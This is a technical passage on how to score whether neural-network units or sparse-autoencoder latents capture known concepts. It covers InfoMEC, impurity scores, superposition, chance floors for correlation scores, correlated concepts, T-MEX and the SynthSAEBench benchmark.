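*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) proposes *InfoMEC*, a three-part measure that avoids the problem with unit D. InfoMEC starts from the mutual information between each unit and each concept, divided by the concept's entropy, so a unit's value does not depend on which other units are available.

- *InfoM* (modularity) corresponds to disentanglement. For each unit, divide its largest value by the sum of its values over all concepts. Average these shares over the units, subtract 1/*K*, and divide by 1 − 1/*K*, so that the result runs from 0 to 1.
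- *InfoC* (compactness) corresponds to completeness. It does the same for each concept over the units, with *N* in place of *K*.
- *InfoE* (explicitness) measures how well a linear model predicts each concept from all the units. For a continuous concept, it equals *R*². The name is unfortunate, since InfoE is closer to informativeness with a linear predictor than to the explicitness in *DCI-ES*.

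On the six sentences, the rescaled shares for A, B, C and D are 0.89, 0.44, 0.21 and 0.15. A now scores highest and D lowest, the reverse of their order in DCI. Although B and C fire only on dogs, their activation also gives information about whether the sentence is a question, because B never fires on a question and C fires only on a question. Mutual information counts this as mixing, which lowers their scores.

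Hsu and colleagues criticise the random-forest version of DCI because it is slow and depends heavily on the depth of the trees. They estimate mutual information for continuous units from the distances between neighbouring data points, because binning gives results that depend too much on the choice of bins. Across their experiments, the rankings of networks by InfoM and by DCI disentanglement had a correlation of 0.80, while the rankings by compactness and by DCI completeness had a correlation of only 0.59.

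If there are more informative units than concepts, modularity and compactness cannot both be perfect, because even when every unit follows a single concept, at least two units must follow the same one. Hsu and colleagues consider modularity more important. On a set of computer-generated shapes, they preferred their own network, with an InfoM (modularity) of 0.95 and an InfoC (compactness) of 0.55, to one with scores of 0.61 and 0.62.

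InfoMEC suits small sets of units better than large dictionaries. InfoM gives every active unit the same weight, so thousands of latents for unlabelled concepts would each contribute a share calculated almost entirely from noise. For InfoE, Hsu and colleagues measure a linear model's fit on the same data they train it on. They had 10,000 examples and only twice as many units as factors, but with 16,384 latents and fewer labelled inputs than latents, a linear model could fit even random labels perfectly.

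### Information that a unit should not have

Real concepts are often correlated. For example, a bird's wings and back are often the same colour, so a unit that tracks wing colour perfectly also carries information about back colour. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, object that disentanglement scores treat this overlap as a defect. They also object that the scores assume one number per concept, miss information hidden in small variations of a unit's value, and sometimes require a way to generate new inputs with chosen concepts, which is rarely practical for real data.

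Their *oracle impurity score* compares each unit with a perfect label instead of with an ideal of independence. After pairing units with concepts, they train a small neural network to predict each concept *j* from each unit *i*, and record its AUROC on new data. They then predict each concept *j* from the true label of concept *i* in the same way. With *k* concepts, each set of results fills a *k* × *k* table, and the score is

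oracle impurity = (2/*k*) × √(sum of squared differences between the two tables)

For example, suppose two concepts are independent, and one unit encodes only its own concept while the other encodes both. The tables differ in one entry, where the AUROC is 1 instead of 0.5, so the impurity is (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5. If the concepts' labels predict each other with an AUROC of 0.7, a unit that predicts the other concept equally well is not impure. A unit that fails to predict its own concept also raises the score, so a high score may mean missing rather than extra information. The individual table entries show which is the case.

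The *niche impurity score* detects information about a concept that is spread over several units. A concept's *niche* contains the units whose absolute correlation with it exceeds a threshold. A neural network predicts the concept from only the units outside the niche. The score is the AUROC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the units outside the niche carry no information about the concept. When ten units share the dog photographs, none has a correlation above 0.29, so at any higher threshold all ten lie outside the niche and together predict the concept perfectly. The score for that concept is about 0.86.

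To test the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built pure and impure units for five correlated concepts. Each pure unit had a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if not. The impure units used the same two ranges, but each range was divided into 16 narrow bands, and the choice of band encoded the other four concepts. Oracle impurity rose from 0.05 for the pure units to 0.23 for the impure ones, and niche impurity rose from 0.66 to 0.72. DCI disentanglement fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9950.

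Even the oracle score detected only part of the hidden information, because an impurity score, like informativeness, depends on what its predictor can decode. The labels of these concepts predict each other with an AUROC of about 0.58. If the small networks had decoded the bands perfectly, every entry for the impure units would have been 1, and the score would have been about 0.75 instead of 0.23.

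Such information matters if later layers use it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two concept bottleneck models of similar accuracy, one that passed on probabilities and one that passed on raw scores. The raw-score model had higher impurity. Replacing randomly chosen concepts with their true values improved the probability model's answers but worsened the raw-score model's. The drawback of the oracle score is the number of predictors to train, which grows with the square of the number of concepts and reaches 12,544 for 112 bird attributes.

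### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts cannot fit into one unit without distortion. The days of the week run in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and a single number cannot preserve that circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such concepts from groups of simpler ones. It defines a feature with several dimensions as *irreducible* if no rotation and shift divides it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. When a place's latitude and longitude are independent, they count as two features. A set of dog breeds also divides into simpler features, because a dog has only one breed.

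Real data rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how nearly a feature meets them. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, so a high value means the parts are hard to separate. The *mixture index* is the largest share of active inputs on which the feature's values along a single direction can be brought close to zero by adding a constant. A low value suggests that the feature is not just several features that are active on different inputs.

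They used these tests with sparse autoencoders for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Changing the activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that those models use such circles for calculations such as adding days to a weekday.

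An autoencoder tends to spread such a circle over many latents. Two directions are enough to describe the plane, but both would have to be active for most days. If many latents each cover part of the circle, fewer need to be active at once. So we should expect low completeness even if the model represents the days perfectly.

The choice of label also affects the score. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, and two units hold each day's horizontal and vertical positions. For the label "Monday", the two units together give an *R*² of only 1/3, and neither unit can have a correlation above 0.58. Yet a threshold on a weighted sum of the two units identifies Monday without error, because Monday lies further out in its own direction than any other day. Using each day's horizontal and vertical positions as the labels would give an *R*² of 1. But the researcher has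 to suspect the circle before choosing those labels, and trying many shapes makes a good fit by chance more likely.

### What superposition does to the scores

Superposition both splits a concept over several units and mixes several concepts in one unit. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* how this affects three common ways of comparing two networks. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) measures whether both networks represent the same pairs of inputs similarly. *Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) makes a related comparison, and linear regression predicts one network's units from the other's.

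Write *z* for the values of *n* features on one input and *y* = *Az* for the activations of *m* units, where *m* is smaller than *n* and the table *A* holds the features' directions. The similarity between the activations for inputs *i* and *j* is

*y*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ = *z*ᵢᵀ*AᵀA z*ⱼ

The product *G* = *AᵀA* lists how much each pair of feature directions overlaps. For two networks with the same features but different directions, Liu and colleagues showed that RSA and linear CKA both approach

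trace(*G*₁*G*₂) / √(trace(*G*₁²) × trace(*G*₂²))

as the number of inputs grows. The features themselves have dropped out, leaving only the way each network encodes them. If both networks choose their directions at random, the score is roughly *m*/(*m* + *n*). Two networks that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units would score about 0.09. In simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them but packed them more tightly.

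The proof assumes that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the figure of 0.09 also requires the two networks' directions to be unrelated. Networks with similar designs and training data may well learn similar directions. The theorem covers comparisons between networks, not with labels, but a similar calculation applies to labels. If *n* uncorrelated features with equal variance pass linearly into *m* units, the *R*² values for predicting each feature from all the units add up to at most *m*, so their average is at most *m*/*n*. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, the average is 2/3, even though the correct feature can be read off perfectly whenever only one is active.

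A low *R*² from raw neurons can therefore reflect crowding instead of missing information. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing networks on recovered features, which can be extracted with sparse autoencoders, for example. In their simulations, autoencoders trained only on the activations restored much of the lost similarity, as long as the features were sparse enough for the number of units. In most of the layers they compared between the image models DINO and CLIP, one model's autoencoder latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, the autoencoder adds another processing step and can split or absorb the features it recovers.

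## How much of a score is chance or correlation between concepts?

A matching score can be high even if no unit has learned a concept of its own. With many units and few labelled inputs, some unit will match any given label by chance. And if two concepts often occur together, a unit for one of them, or for a mixture of the two, correlates with both.

Joshi and colleagues studied both effects with units they constructed instead of trained. They drew concept values at random and computed the units from them by a known rule. Some units were copies of one concept, some were weighted sums of several, and some were random numbers. Since they knew what every unit contained, they could tell when a score was wrong. Their main tests covered the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) with one-to-one matching, the *R*² of a regression on all the units, and the disentanglement part of DCI, which is high if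 each unit helps predict only one concept.

MCC matters most in practice because researchers use it most. Joshi and colleagues searched major machine-learning venues from 2020 to 2025 for work on nonlinear independent component analysis and on *causal representation learning*, which tries to recover hidden variables that influence one another. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 used MCC, nine used *R*² and two used DCI. Several others used no standard measure.

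Joshi and colleagues propose four properties for a sound score:

- It depends on how the units encode the concepts, and not on how strongly the concepts correlate with each other.
- It is 1 if the units recover everything that varies independently, and below 1 if they miss any of it. Leaving out a concept that the others fully determine costs nothing.
- It stays the same if a network encodes the same concepts equally well with more units.
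- It is about 0 for units that carry no information.

None of the measures has all four.

| Property | MCC | *R*² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores correlation between concepts | no | yes | partly |
| Detects missing information | no | partly | partly |
| Ignores surplus units | no | no | no |
| Near 0 for random units | no | yes | partly |

*R*² does well here partly because it gives the maximum score to any reversible linear mixture of the concepts, however strongly they correlate. Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated concepts, but a high value doesn't mean that any concept has its own unit.

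### What random units score

Suppose that none of *m* units carries any information about a concept, and that we measure their correlations with it on *n* independent inputs. The measured correlations will not be exactly zero. They scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, and for large *n* they follow the bell curve. The probability that one of them exceeds a value *t* in size is then roughly e^(−*nt*²/2), so we expect about *m* × e^(−*nt*²/2) of the units to exceed it. The largest correlation lies near the value of *t* at which this number falls to one:

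*m* × e^(−*nt*²/2) = 1, so *t* = √(2 ln *m* / *n*)

The *chance floor* is the score that useless units still get. With 4,096 units and 500 inputs, it is 0.18. Averaging over many concepts does not lower it, because each concept is still matched to whichever unit happens to fit it best. One-to-one matching hardly lowers it if there are many more units than concepts.

Joshi and colleagues derive the same formula, but they advise treating MCC as unreliable once the number of units exceeds a tenth of the number of samples (*m*/*n* > 0.1). The formula does not support that rule, because it depends on *m* only through log *m*.

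| Units (*m*) | Samples (*n*) | *m*/*n* | Chance floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 4,096 | 410 | 10 | 0.20 |

The first two rows have the same ratio, but the floor is more than twelve times higher in the first. The last row resembles Joshi and colleagues' example of a language model scored on a few hundred samples. Its ratio is a hundred times their limit, yet a correlation of 0.6 would still be far above the floor. The number of samples needed to reach a given floor is more useful than the ratio. Lowering the floor to *f* with *m* units takes 2 ln *m* / *f*² samples, which is about 1,660 for 4,096 units and a floor of 0.1. Doubling the number of units adds only about 140 samples.

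In the experiments behind the rule, Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise, with half as many units as samples and as many concepts as units. Next to it they list the formula's value for ten units and 20 samples, which is 0.48. They attribute the gap to the approximation, which is rough for so few units and samples.

We can check this against the exact distribution, which is known for normally distributed data. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that the squared correlation between two unrelated variables then follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (*n* − 2)/2. For ten units and 20 samples, the average best match is about 0.42. A one-to-one score cannot be higher than that on average, so the approximation does not explain a score of 0.83. The experiment shows that noise can score well in small samples,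 but its numbers do not reliably show how well.

For very small samples, the simple formula can exceed 1. With 4,096 units and ten samples it gives 1.29, which no correlation can reach. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived a version that works at any sample size:

√(1 − *m*^(−2/(*n* − 2)))

This gives 0.94 for the same example and nearly equals the simple formula when *n* is large. If the label follows the bell curve, the best chance correlation is unlikely to exceed this value by much for large *m*, whatever the units look like. Zhang also proves that the best correlation approaches this value if the units are independent and follow the bell curve, whatever the label looks like. The formula can therefore be used with a yes-or-no label if the units meet those conditions. It isn't guaranteed to hold when the label is a rare yes-or-no concept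 and the units are zero on most inputs, as is usual with sparse autoencoders.

### Rare concepts and rarely active units

Suppose 3 of 300 photographs contain a dog, and a latent fires on exactly one photograph, which happens to be one of the three. The Matthews formula gives a correlation of

(1 × 297 − 0 × 2) / √(1 × 3 × 297 × 299) = 0.58

Suppose each of 4,096 latents fires on one random photograph, with a 1% chance that it shows a dog. About 41 of them should then reach a correlation of 0.58 by chance. The chance-floor formula gives only 0.24 because it assumes that correlations follow a bell curve, and those of rarely active latents do not. Nearly all of these latents have a correlation slightly below zero, and the rest have a correlation of 0.58, which would be ten standard deviations from zero on the bell curve.

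A large *n* therefore doesn't rule out high correlations by chance when a concept has few positives. With 3 dogs in 30,000 photographs, a latent that fires only once, on a dog, correlates with the concept at 0.58, although we would expect fewer than one such latent among the 4,096. With 30 dogs, the same single hit gives a correlation of only 0.18. It helps to exclude concepts with only a handful of positives and latents that fire only a few times.

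The number of independent inputs can also be much smaller than the total number of inputs. Suppose we score 4,096 units against the concept "legal text" on 10,000 tokens from 100 documents, and the concept has the same value throughout each document. If the units' activations are also nearly constant within each document, we have about 100 independent inputs, and the floor is 0.41 instead of 0.04.

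### Searching harder raises the floor

Optimising any other choice, such as a threshold, has a similar effect to adding units. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark on recovering concepts from language models, ranks each autoencoder latent by its best score over nine thresholds before selecting latents for a concept. At worst, this is equivalent to having nine times as many latents, which would raise the chance floor from 0.18 to 0.21 with 4,096 latents and 500 inputs. The real increase is smaller because a latent behaves similarly at neighbouring thresholds.

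Chance can produce much higher correlations when units are combined. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, studied the highest correlation that noise can reach with the best weighted sum of *s* variables out of *m*. If the variables are uncorrelated, the squared correlation times the number of inputs, *n*, behaves like the sum of the *s* largest values among *m* squared draws from a standard normal distribution. For 4,096 units and 500 inputs, the correlation is about 0.17 for the best single unit and 0.47 for the best ten combined. A *k*-sparse probe, which predicts a concept from *k* selected units, can therefore score higher on its own training data as *k* grows, even if no unit carries any information about the concept.

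Fan and colleagues illustrate the danger with gene activity measured in 90 people. They predicted one gene's activity from 47,292 other measurements. A standard method selected 25 of these, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. If the measurements were pure noise and we picked the best predictors one at a time, each would explain about a fifth of the variance still unexplained, so ten picks would already give a correlation of about 0.94.

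The exact floor for a combination depends on the correlations between the variables, which the formula above leaves out. Fan and colleagues therefore estimate it with a *multiplier bootstrap*, which keeps the real variables, replaces the label with random numbers, and repeats the search many times.

### Choosing on one sample and scoring on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the unit on one set of data and score it on another, as *Net2Vec* did. With 4,096 units unrelated to the concept and two samples of 250 inputs each, the best correlation on the first sample is around 0.25. The same unit's correlation on the second sample averages zero, but its absolute value averages 0.05, so it is better to fix the sign on the first sample as well.

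*SPARC* (2025), which trains sparse autoencoders shared between several models, follows this procedure. It trains a small classifier on each of 20 candidate latents, picks the latent with the lowest error on a validation set, and reports that latent's error on a test set. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks latents on one labelled sample of detector events and re-evaluates them on another. Longon and colleagues average their matching scores over five cross-validation folds. The researcher has to tune everything on the first sample, including thresholds, the one-to-one matching and the number of units in a probe. Each text document should go entirely into one sample or the other, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

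Splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for choosing a unit, which makes it easier to choose the wrong one. Suppose one unit has a true correlation of 0.2 with the concept and the other 4,095 have none. On 250 inputs, one of the 4,095 will usually score highest by chance, and its score on the second sample will be near zero. A held-out score is therefore a fair estimate for the chosen unit but can underestimate the best unit in the network. Using more labelled data to select the unit reduces this problem.

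### Shuffled labels and random units

We can measure the floor, rather than remove it, by shuffling the labels among the inputs and repeating the entire analysis, including every choice of unit and threshold. Shuffling breaks any link between units and concepts but preserves the base rates, the units' firing patterns and the correlations among the units. In the example with three dogs, the measured floor would be at least 0.58. After a thousand shuffles, we can compare the real score with the average and with the top 5% of shuffled scores. If the inputs are tokens grouped into documents, we have to shuffle labels between documents, because shuffling individual tokens would underestimate the floor.

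Joshi and colleagues recommend a baseline of random units, with as many units, samples and concepts as the real comparison. They tried uniform and bell-curve noise, got nearly identical results, and concluded that the floor does not depend on the distribution. But both kinds of noise vary on every input, unlike the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For the rare dogs, such noise would give a floor near 0.24, but the latents' real floor is more than twice that. Random units should therefore fire as often as the real ones, as the controls in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* do. Some studies use autoencoders with random weights for a similar purpose.

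A score above these baselines shows only that the unit carries some information about the label. If dogs and leads usually appear together, a lead detector will beat any shuffled baseline for "dog", even on held-out data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes scores computed on the data used for fitting from tests of predictions made in advance about new information. One such test would be to check whether a supposed dog detector responds to photographs of dogs without leads.

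### Missing concepts and surplus units

Some errors remain however much data we collect. Joshi and colleagues took ten independent concepts and kept a perfect unit for only some of them. MCC stayed at 1 even with a single unit left, because they averaged over the matched pairs instead of all ten concepts. *R*² fell in proportion to the number of units kept, to about 0.3 with three.

DCI's response to missing concepts is harder to predict. Joshi and colleagues prove that its disentanglement score approaches 1 in large samples even if concepts are missing, because no unit helps to predict a missing concept, so that concept gets no weight. In their experiment, however, the score fell as they removed units. This may be because of how the importances are scaled. In the version described earlier, the importances for each concept add up to 1, so a missing concept has as much weight as any other,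 but noise spreads that weight over the units.

A network can lack a unit for a concept without losing information. If one concept is the cube of another, one unit is enough for both, and *R*² and DCI stayed near 1 when Joshi and colleagues dropped the redundant one. A concept can also depend on two others together, as voltage equals current times resistance. Dropping its unit loses no information either, but *R*² and DCI fell because their predictors failed to find the relationship. MCC stayed at 1 here too, but it does so regardless of what information is missing.

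Surplus units cause different problems. In one test by Joshi and colleagues, two units encoded each angle-like concept as its sine and cosine, which determine the value together but not separately. For an angle spread evenly over the full circle, the correlation with its sine is only √6/π = 0.78. MCC was about 0.85 with two units per concept. With ten units per concept, each covering part of the range, MCC fell to about 0.65, even though the concepts remained fully recoverable and DCI stayed near 1. Joshi and colleagues call this a failure of MCC, but as with any split concept, whether it is one depends on whether we need a single unit for the concept.

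DCI's disentanglement score can rise with the number of units even when every unit mixes several concepts. Joshi and colleagues made every unit a weighted sum of five concepts and increased the number of units. Disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per concept to about 0.80 with ten, probably because some mixtures happen to be nearly pure when there are more of them. For random mixtures of five independent concepts with equal variance, the best unit for a given concept typically has a correlation of 0.78 with it if there are ten units and 0.90 if there are 50. The predictor can use only those units, and the rest then have no weight in the score. The maximal-match average would rise for the same reason. Comparing two networks with different numbers of units therefore requires a baseline of random mixtures for each size.

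### How correlated concepts inflate the score

Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be two concepts with a variance of 1 and a correlation of *ρ*, and let a unit compute their sum. The covariance between the unit and *y*₁ is 1 + *ρ*, and the unit's variance is 2 + 2*ρ*, so their correlation is

(1 + *ρ*) / √(2 + 2*ρ*) = √((1 + *ρ*)/2)

By symmetry, the unit has the same correlation with *y*₂. The correlation is 0.71 if the concepts are uncorrelated and 0.95 if *ρ* is 0.8, although the unit computes the same sum in both cases.

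Joshi and colleagues use this in an example with three concepts and three units. One concept is independent of the others and has a perfect unit. The other two units both compute the sum of the two remaining concepts, so the network does not separate these at all. The MCC is

(1 + 2√((1 + *ρ*)/2)) / 3

which rises from 0.80 at *ρ* = 0 to 0.97 at *ρ* = 0.8. A reader who saw only the 0.97 would conclude that the network had a nearly perfect unit for every concept.

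Negative correlations can push the score either way, depending on the weights. If *ρ* approaches −1, *y*₂ becomes a mirror image of *y*₁. Equal weights then cancel, the units lose their connection with both concepts, and the MCC falls towards 1/3. With unequal weights, something is left over. If the units compute *y*₁ + *εy*₂ and *εy*₁ + *y*₂, with *ε* between 0 and 1, each has a correlation with its main concept of

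(1 + *ερ*) / √(1 + *ε*² + 2*ερ*)

This reaches its minimum, √(1 − *ε*²), at *ρ* = −*ε* and approaches 1 at both extremes.

| Correlation between the two concepts | MCC, equal weights | MCC, weights 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Joshi and colleagues state as a general result that MCC approaches 1 at both extremes for mixed units, but their own example with equal weights shows that this holds only if the weights do not cancel. A unit that instead computes the difference *y*₁ − *y*₂ loses its correlation with both concepts as *ρ* approaches 1. Strong negative correlations are rarer than strong positive ones when there are many concepts. Ten concepts can all correlate with each other at 0.8, but they cannot all correlate below −0.11.

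Correlation between concepts can also raise the score for a concept that no unit has learned. Suppose "dog" and "lead" have a correlation of 0.8, and a network has a perfect dog unit but no other useful units. The maximal-match average over the two concepts is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.90. One-to-one matching prevents the dog unit from being used for both concepts, but if the network had a duplicate dog unit, the average would again be 0.90. *R*² has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the dog unit predicts "lead" with an *R*² of 0.64.

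### Separating the concepts

The most direct remedy is a test set in which the concepts are uncorrelated. For two yes-or-no concepts, such a set has equal numbers of inputs with both concepts, neither, only the first, and only the second. The mixed unit's correlation with either concept then stays at 0.71, and the dog unit's correlation with "lead" is zero. Balancing each label separately can leave the concepts correlated. *SPARC* samples equal numbers of inputs with and without a concept, but most of the leads could still appear in the inputs with dogs.

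Balanced sets require a lot of data. Suppose two concepts each have a base rate of 50% and their correlation is 0.8. Each appears without the other in only 5% of inputs, so 10,000 inputs yield a balanced set of at most 2,000. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, many of which may never occur in natural data.

A researcher can create the missing combinations instead. Klotz and colleagues use images that differ in exactly one concept and check whether the matched latent responds in the right direction. This removes the correlation between labelled concepts, but editing an image may also change something unlabelled. Any artificially balanced set also changes the base rates, which affects precision and correlation, so its scores do not describe performance on natural inputs.

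*Partial correlation* adjusts for the other concept by calculation. For a unit *u* and a concept *y*, with another concept *w* held fixed, it is

(*r*ᵤᵧ − *r*ᵤ*w* × *r*ᵧ*w*) / √((1 − *r*ᵤ*w*²)(1 − *r*ᵧ*w*²))

where each *r* is an ordinary correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. Suppose an imperfect dog unit has a correlation of 0.9 with "dog" and responds to leads only because they accompany dogs. With a correlation of 0.8 between the concepts, its correlation with "lead" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Its partial correlation with "lead", holding "dog" fixed, is zero, while its partial correlation with "dog", holding "lead" fixed, is 0.78.

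Partial correlation should not simply replace ordinary correlation in MCC, because it would score mixed units too highly. If a unit computes *y*₁ + *y*₂, it varies only with *y*₁ once we hold *y*₂ fixed, so its partial correlation with *y*₁ is 1. Its partial correlation with *y*₂ is 1 for the same reason. Matching the unit to either concept would therefore give it a perfect score. To detect the mixture, we would have to check all of the unit's partial correlations and see that two of them are high.

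The adjustment also works only for labeled concepts and linear relationships. It needs more data when concepts are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.95, for example, only about 10% of one concept's variance is independent of the other.

### Testing whether a unit measures only one concept

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose the *test-based measurement exclusivity* score (T-MEX), which is based on all of a unit's relationships. They object that MCC inflates the scores of mixed units. It does, but they overstate the problem by saying that these units get a perfect score of 1, since the formula above reaches 1 only in the limit.

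1. Write down a table of what each unit should measure, with 1 for a concept that the unit should represent and 0 for every other concept.
2. For each unit and concept, run a statistical test of whether the two are independent once all the other concepts are known. This is a test of *conditional independence*.
3. Record 1 if the test rejects independence and 0 if it does not.
4. Count the entries in which the two tables differ.

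A T-MEX of 0 is perfect, and higher values are worse. Even perfect units will not always get 0, because tests make errors. If each test has a false-alarm rate of *α* and detects a real relationship with a probability of at least *β*, the expected score for perfect units is at most

*α* × (number of expected zeros) + (1 − *β*) × (number of expected ones)

Yao and colleagues tested the score on a simulated problem with five variables, where the aim was to estimate the effect of one variable on another when a hidden variable, *Z*₁, influences both. A learned unit stood in for *Z*₁, so it should not contain information about two other hidden variables, *Z*₂ and *Z*₃. They compared a well-trained unit, a barely trained one, and the well-trained unit with 0.2 × *Z*₂ added and 0.1 × *Z*₃ subtracted.

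| Unit | T-MEX | *R*² for *Z*₁ | *R*² for *Z*₂ | *R*² for *Z*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The well-trained unit predicts *Z*₂ and *Z*₃ fairly well only because they depend on *Z*₁. The mixed unit has lower *R*² scores for these unwanted variables, so it looks purer by that measure. T-MEX ranks the units correctly, and its value for the well-trained unit is close to 0.10, the total allowed by two false-alarm rates of 5%. Unlike *R*², T-MEX also tracked the error in the estimated effect.

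Yao and colleagues then trained 2,400 classifiers to recognise grooming in videos of ants, some of which had been exposed to a chemical in a randomised experiment. A good classifier's output should depend on whether the ants are grooming, but for the same grooming behaviour it should not depend on whether they were exposed. Among classifiers with an accuracy above 80%, those that failed this test gave more biased estimates of the exposure's effect on grooming (*p* = 0.0047). This is useful evidence from real data, but it concerns a single trained output with a known target.

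Scoring a large dictionary is much harder because 4,096 units and 100 concepts require 409,600 tests. A false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 20,000 mismatches even if every unit were perfect. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests when all the tests use the same sample, but a strict correction makes weak relationships hard to detect. The researcher also needs to know in advance which unit should measure which concept. If the units come from an unsupervised method, they first have to find the matches on separate data.

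Conditional independence is difficult to test. Yao and colleagues cite a proof that, if the variables held fixed are continuous, no test can both control its false-alarm rate and detect every kind of dependence. Their chosen test checks for a change in an average and relies on a regression that estimates that average well. Joshi and colleagues judge that T-MEX fails to ignore surplus units, mishandles missing ones, and only partly meets the other two requirements. It returned no value in small samples.

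T-MEX also counts relationships without measuring their strength. Adding 0.2 × *Z*₂ to a unit counts as one mismatch, and so would adding 2 × *Z*₂. With enough data, a test will detect a trace of another concept too small to matter in practice. A table of partial correlations, with their uncertainty, shows how strong each unwanted relationship is.

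## How do trained networks score when the true features are known?

Joshi and colleagues tested scores on units they had constructed. Other researchers have tested trained units, the latents of sparse autoencoders, using synthetic data whose true features are known. These autoencoders miss many of the features, and the designs that reconstruct the activations best often recover the features poorly.

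### A benchmark with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* generates activations with 768 dimensions from 16,384 features. Each feature has a random direction, which the researchers adjust slightly to reduce its overlap with the others. The generator builds each activation in four steps.

1. It decides which features are active. The most common feature has a probability of 40% and the rarest about 0.05%, and some features tend to occur together.
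2. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a general feature such as "animal" has more specific ones such as "dog" below it. A feature can be active only if the one above it is, and at most one of the four features directly below the same parent can be active at a time.
3. It draws a strength for each active feature, typically between 4 and 5. A feature in a tree is stronger when its parent is stronger.
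4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds the results, and adds a constant offset.

On average, 34 features are active at once. The researchers compared five autoencoder designs. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations each, and varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45.

- The *standard* design adds a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations.
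- *BatchTopK* keeps only the largest activations in each batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents.
- *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each latent and outputs zero below it.
- *Matryoshka* is a version of BatchTopK that must also reconstruct the activations from its first 128 latents alone, its first 512 and its first 2,048. This encourages it to use the earliest latents for general features.
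- *Matching Pursuit* picks latents one at a time. After each pick it subtracts that latent's contribution and looks for the latent that best fits what is left.

Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best, with the highest mean correlation coefficient (MCC, here the average cosine between matched directions) and a peak F1 of about 0.88, although they explained relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but scored poorly on MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.

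For comparison, the researchers trained a supervised probe on the activations for each of the 4,096 most common features. These probes reached an average F1 of 0.97, so a linear classifier can read the features almost perfectly, and the autoencoders' lower scores are not due to information missing from the activations. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, while a latent counts as firing at any value above zero. Tuning the latents' thresholds too might close part of the gap.

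The researchers also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlap more, and most designs explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. The researchers conclude that its step-by-step selection can use accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction without learning the features.

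Autoencoders can score higher than an F1 of 0.88 on this benchmark. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin, who co-created the benchmark, describes how an AI agent raised the best F1 to 0.95 overnight. He suspects many of the gains came from over-optimising for this one synthetic model, and he planned to test the new designs on variants of it.

### Why directions and firings can favour different autoencoders

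When the researchers made the features' strengths more variable, MCC rose for every design, while F1 fell. MCC depends on the latents' directions, and F1 depends on when they fire.

A rough calculation shows why this can happen. The activations in the standard version have an average length of 28. If we spread that length evenly over 768 dimensions, the part along any one unrelated direction is typically about 28/√768, or 1. A feature with a strength of 4 or 5 stands out from this background, but one with a strength of 1 does not. More variable strengths produce more very strong activations, which make the feature's direction easier to learn. They also produce more weak ones, which a latent can't separate from interference, so it misses some of them or fires when the feature is absent.

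The number of active latents also affects the two scores differently. F1 declines in most designs once too many latents are active, but in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a later paper by Chanin, MCC stayed level or rose slightly as the number went from 15 to 45. Extra firings on inputs without the feature lower a latent's precision but don't necessarily change its direction much. Choosing an autoencoder by MCC could therefore lead to many more false alarms than choosing by F1.

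### Good reconstruction with few of the true features

The autoencoders in *SynthSAEBench* have too few latents to cover every feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 latents for 3,200 features and set the average number of active latents to 20, the true average number of active features. The features were independent and had random directions, but they shared only 100 dimensions. For features with a typical strength of 1, the interference along an unrelated direction was therefore about √20/√100, or 0.45. Relative to the features' strength, that is about twice the interference in *SynthSAEBench*.

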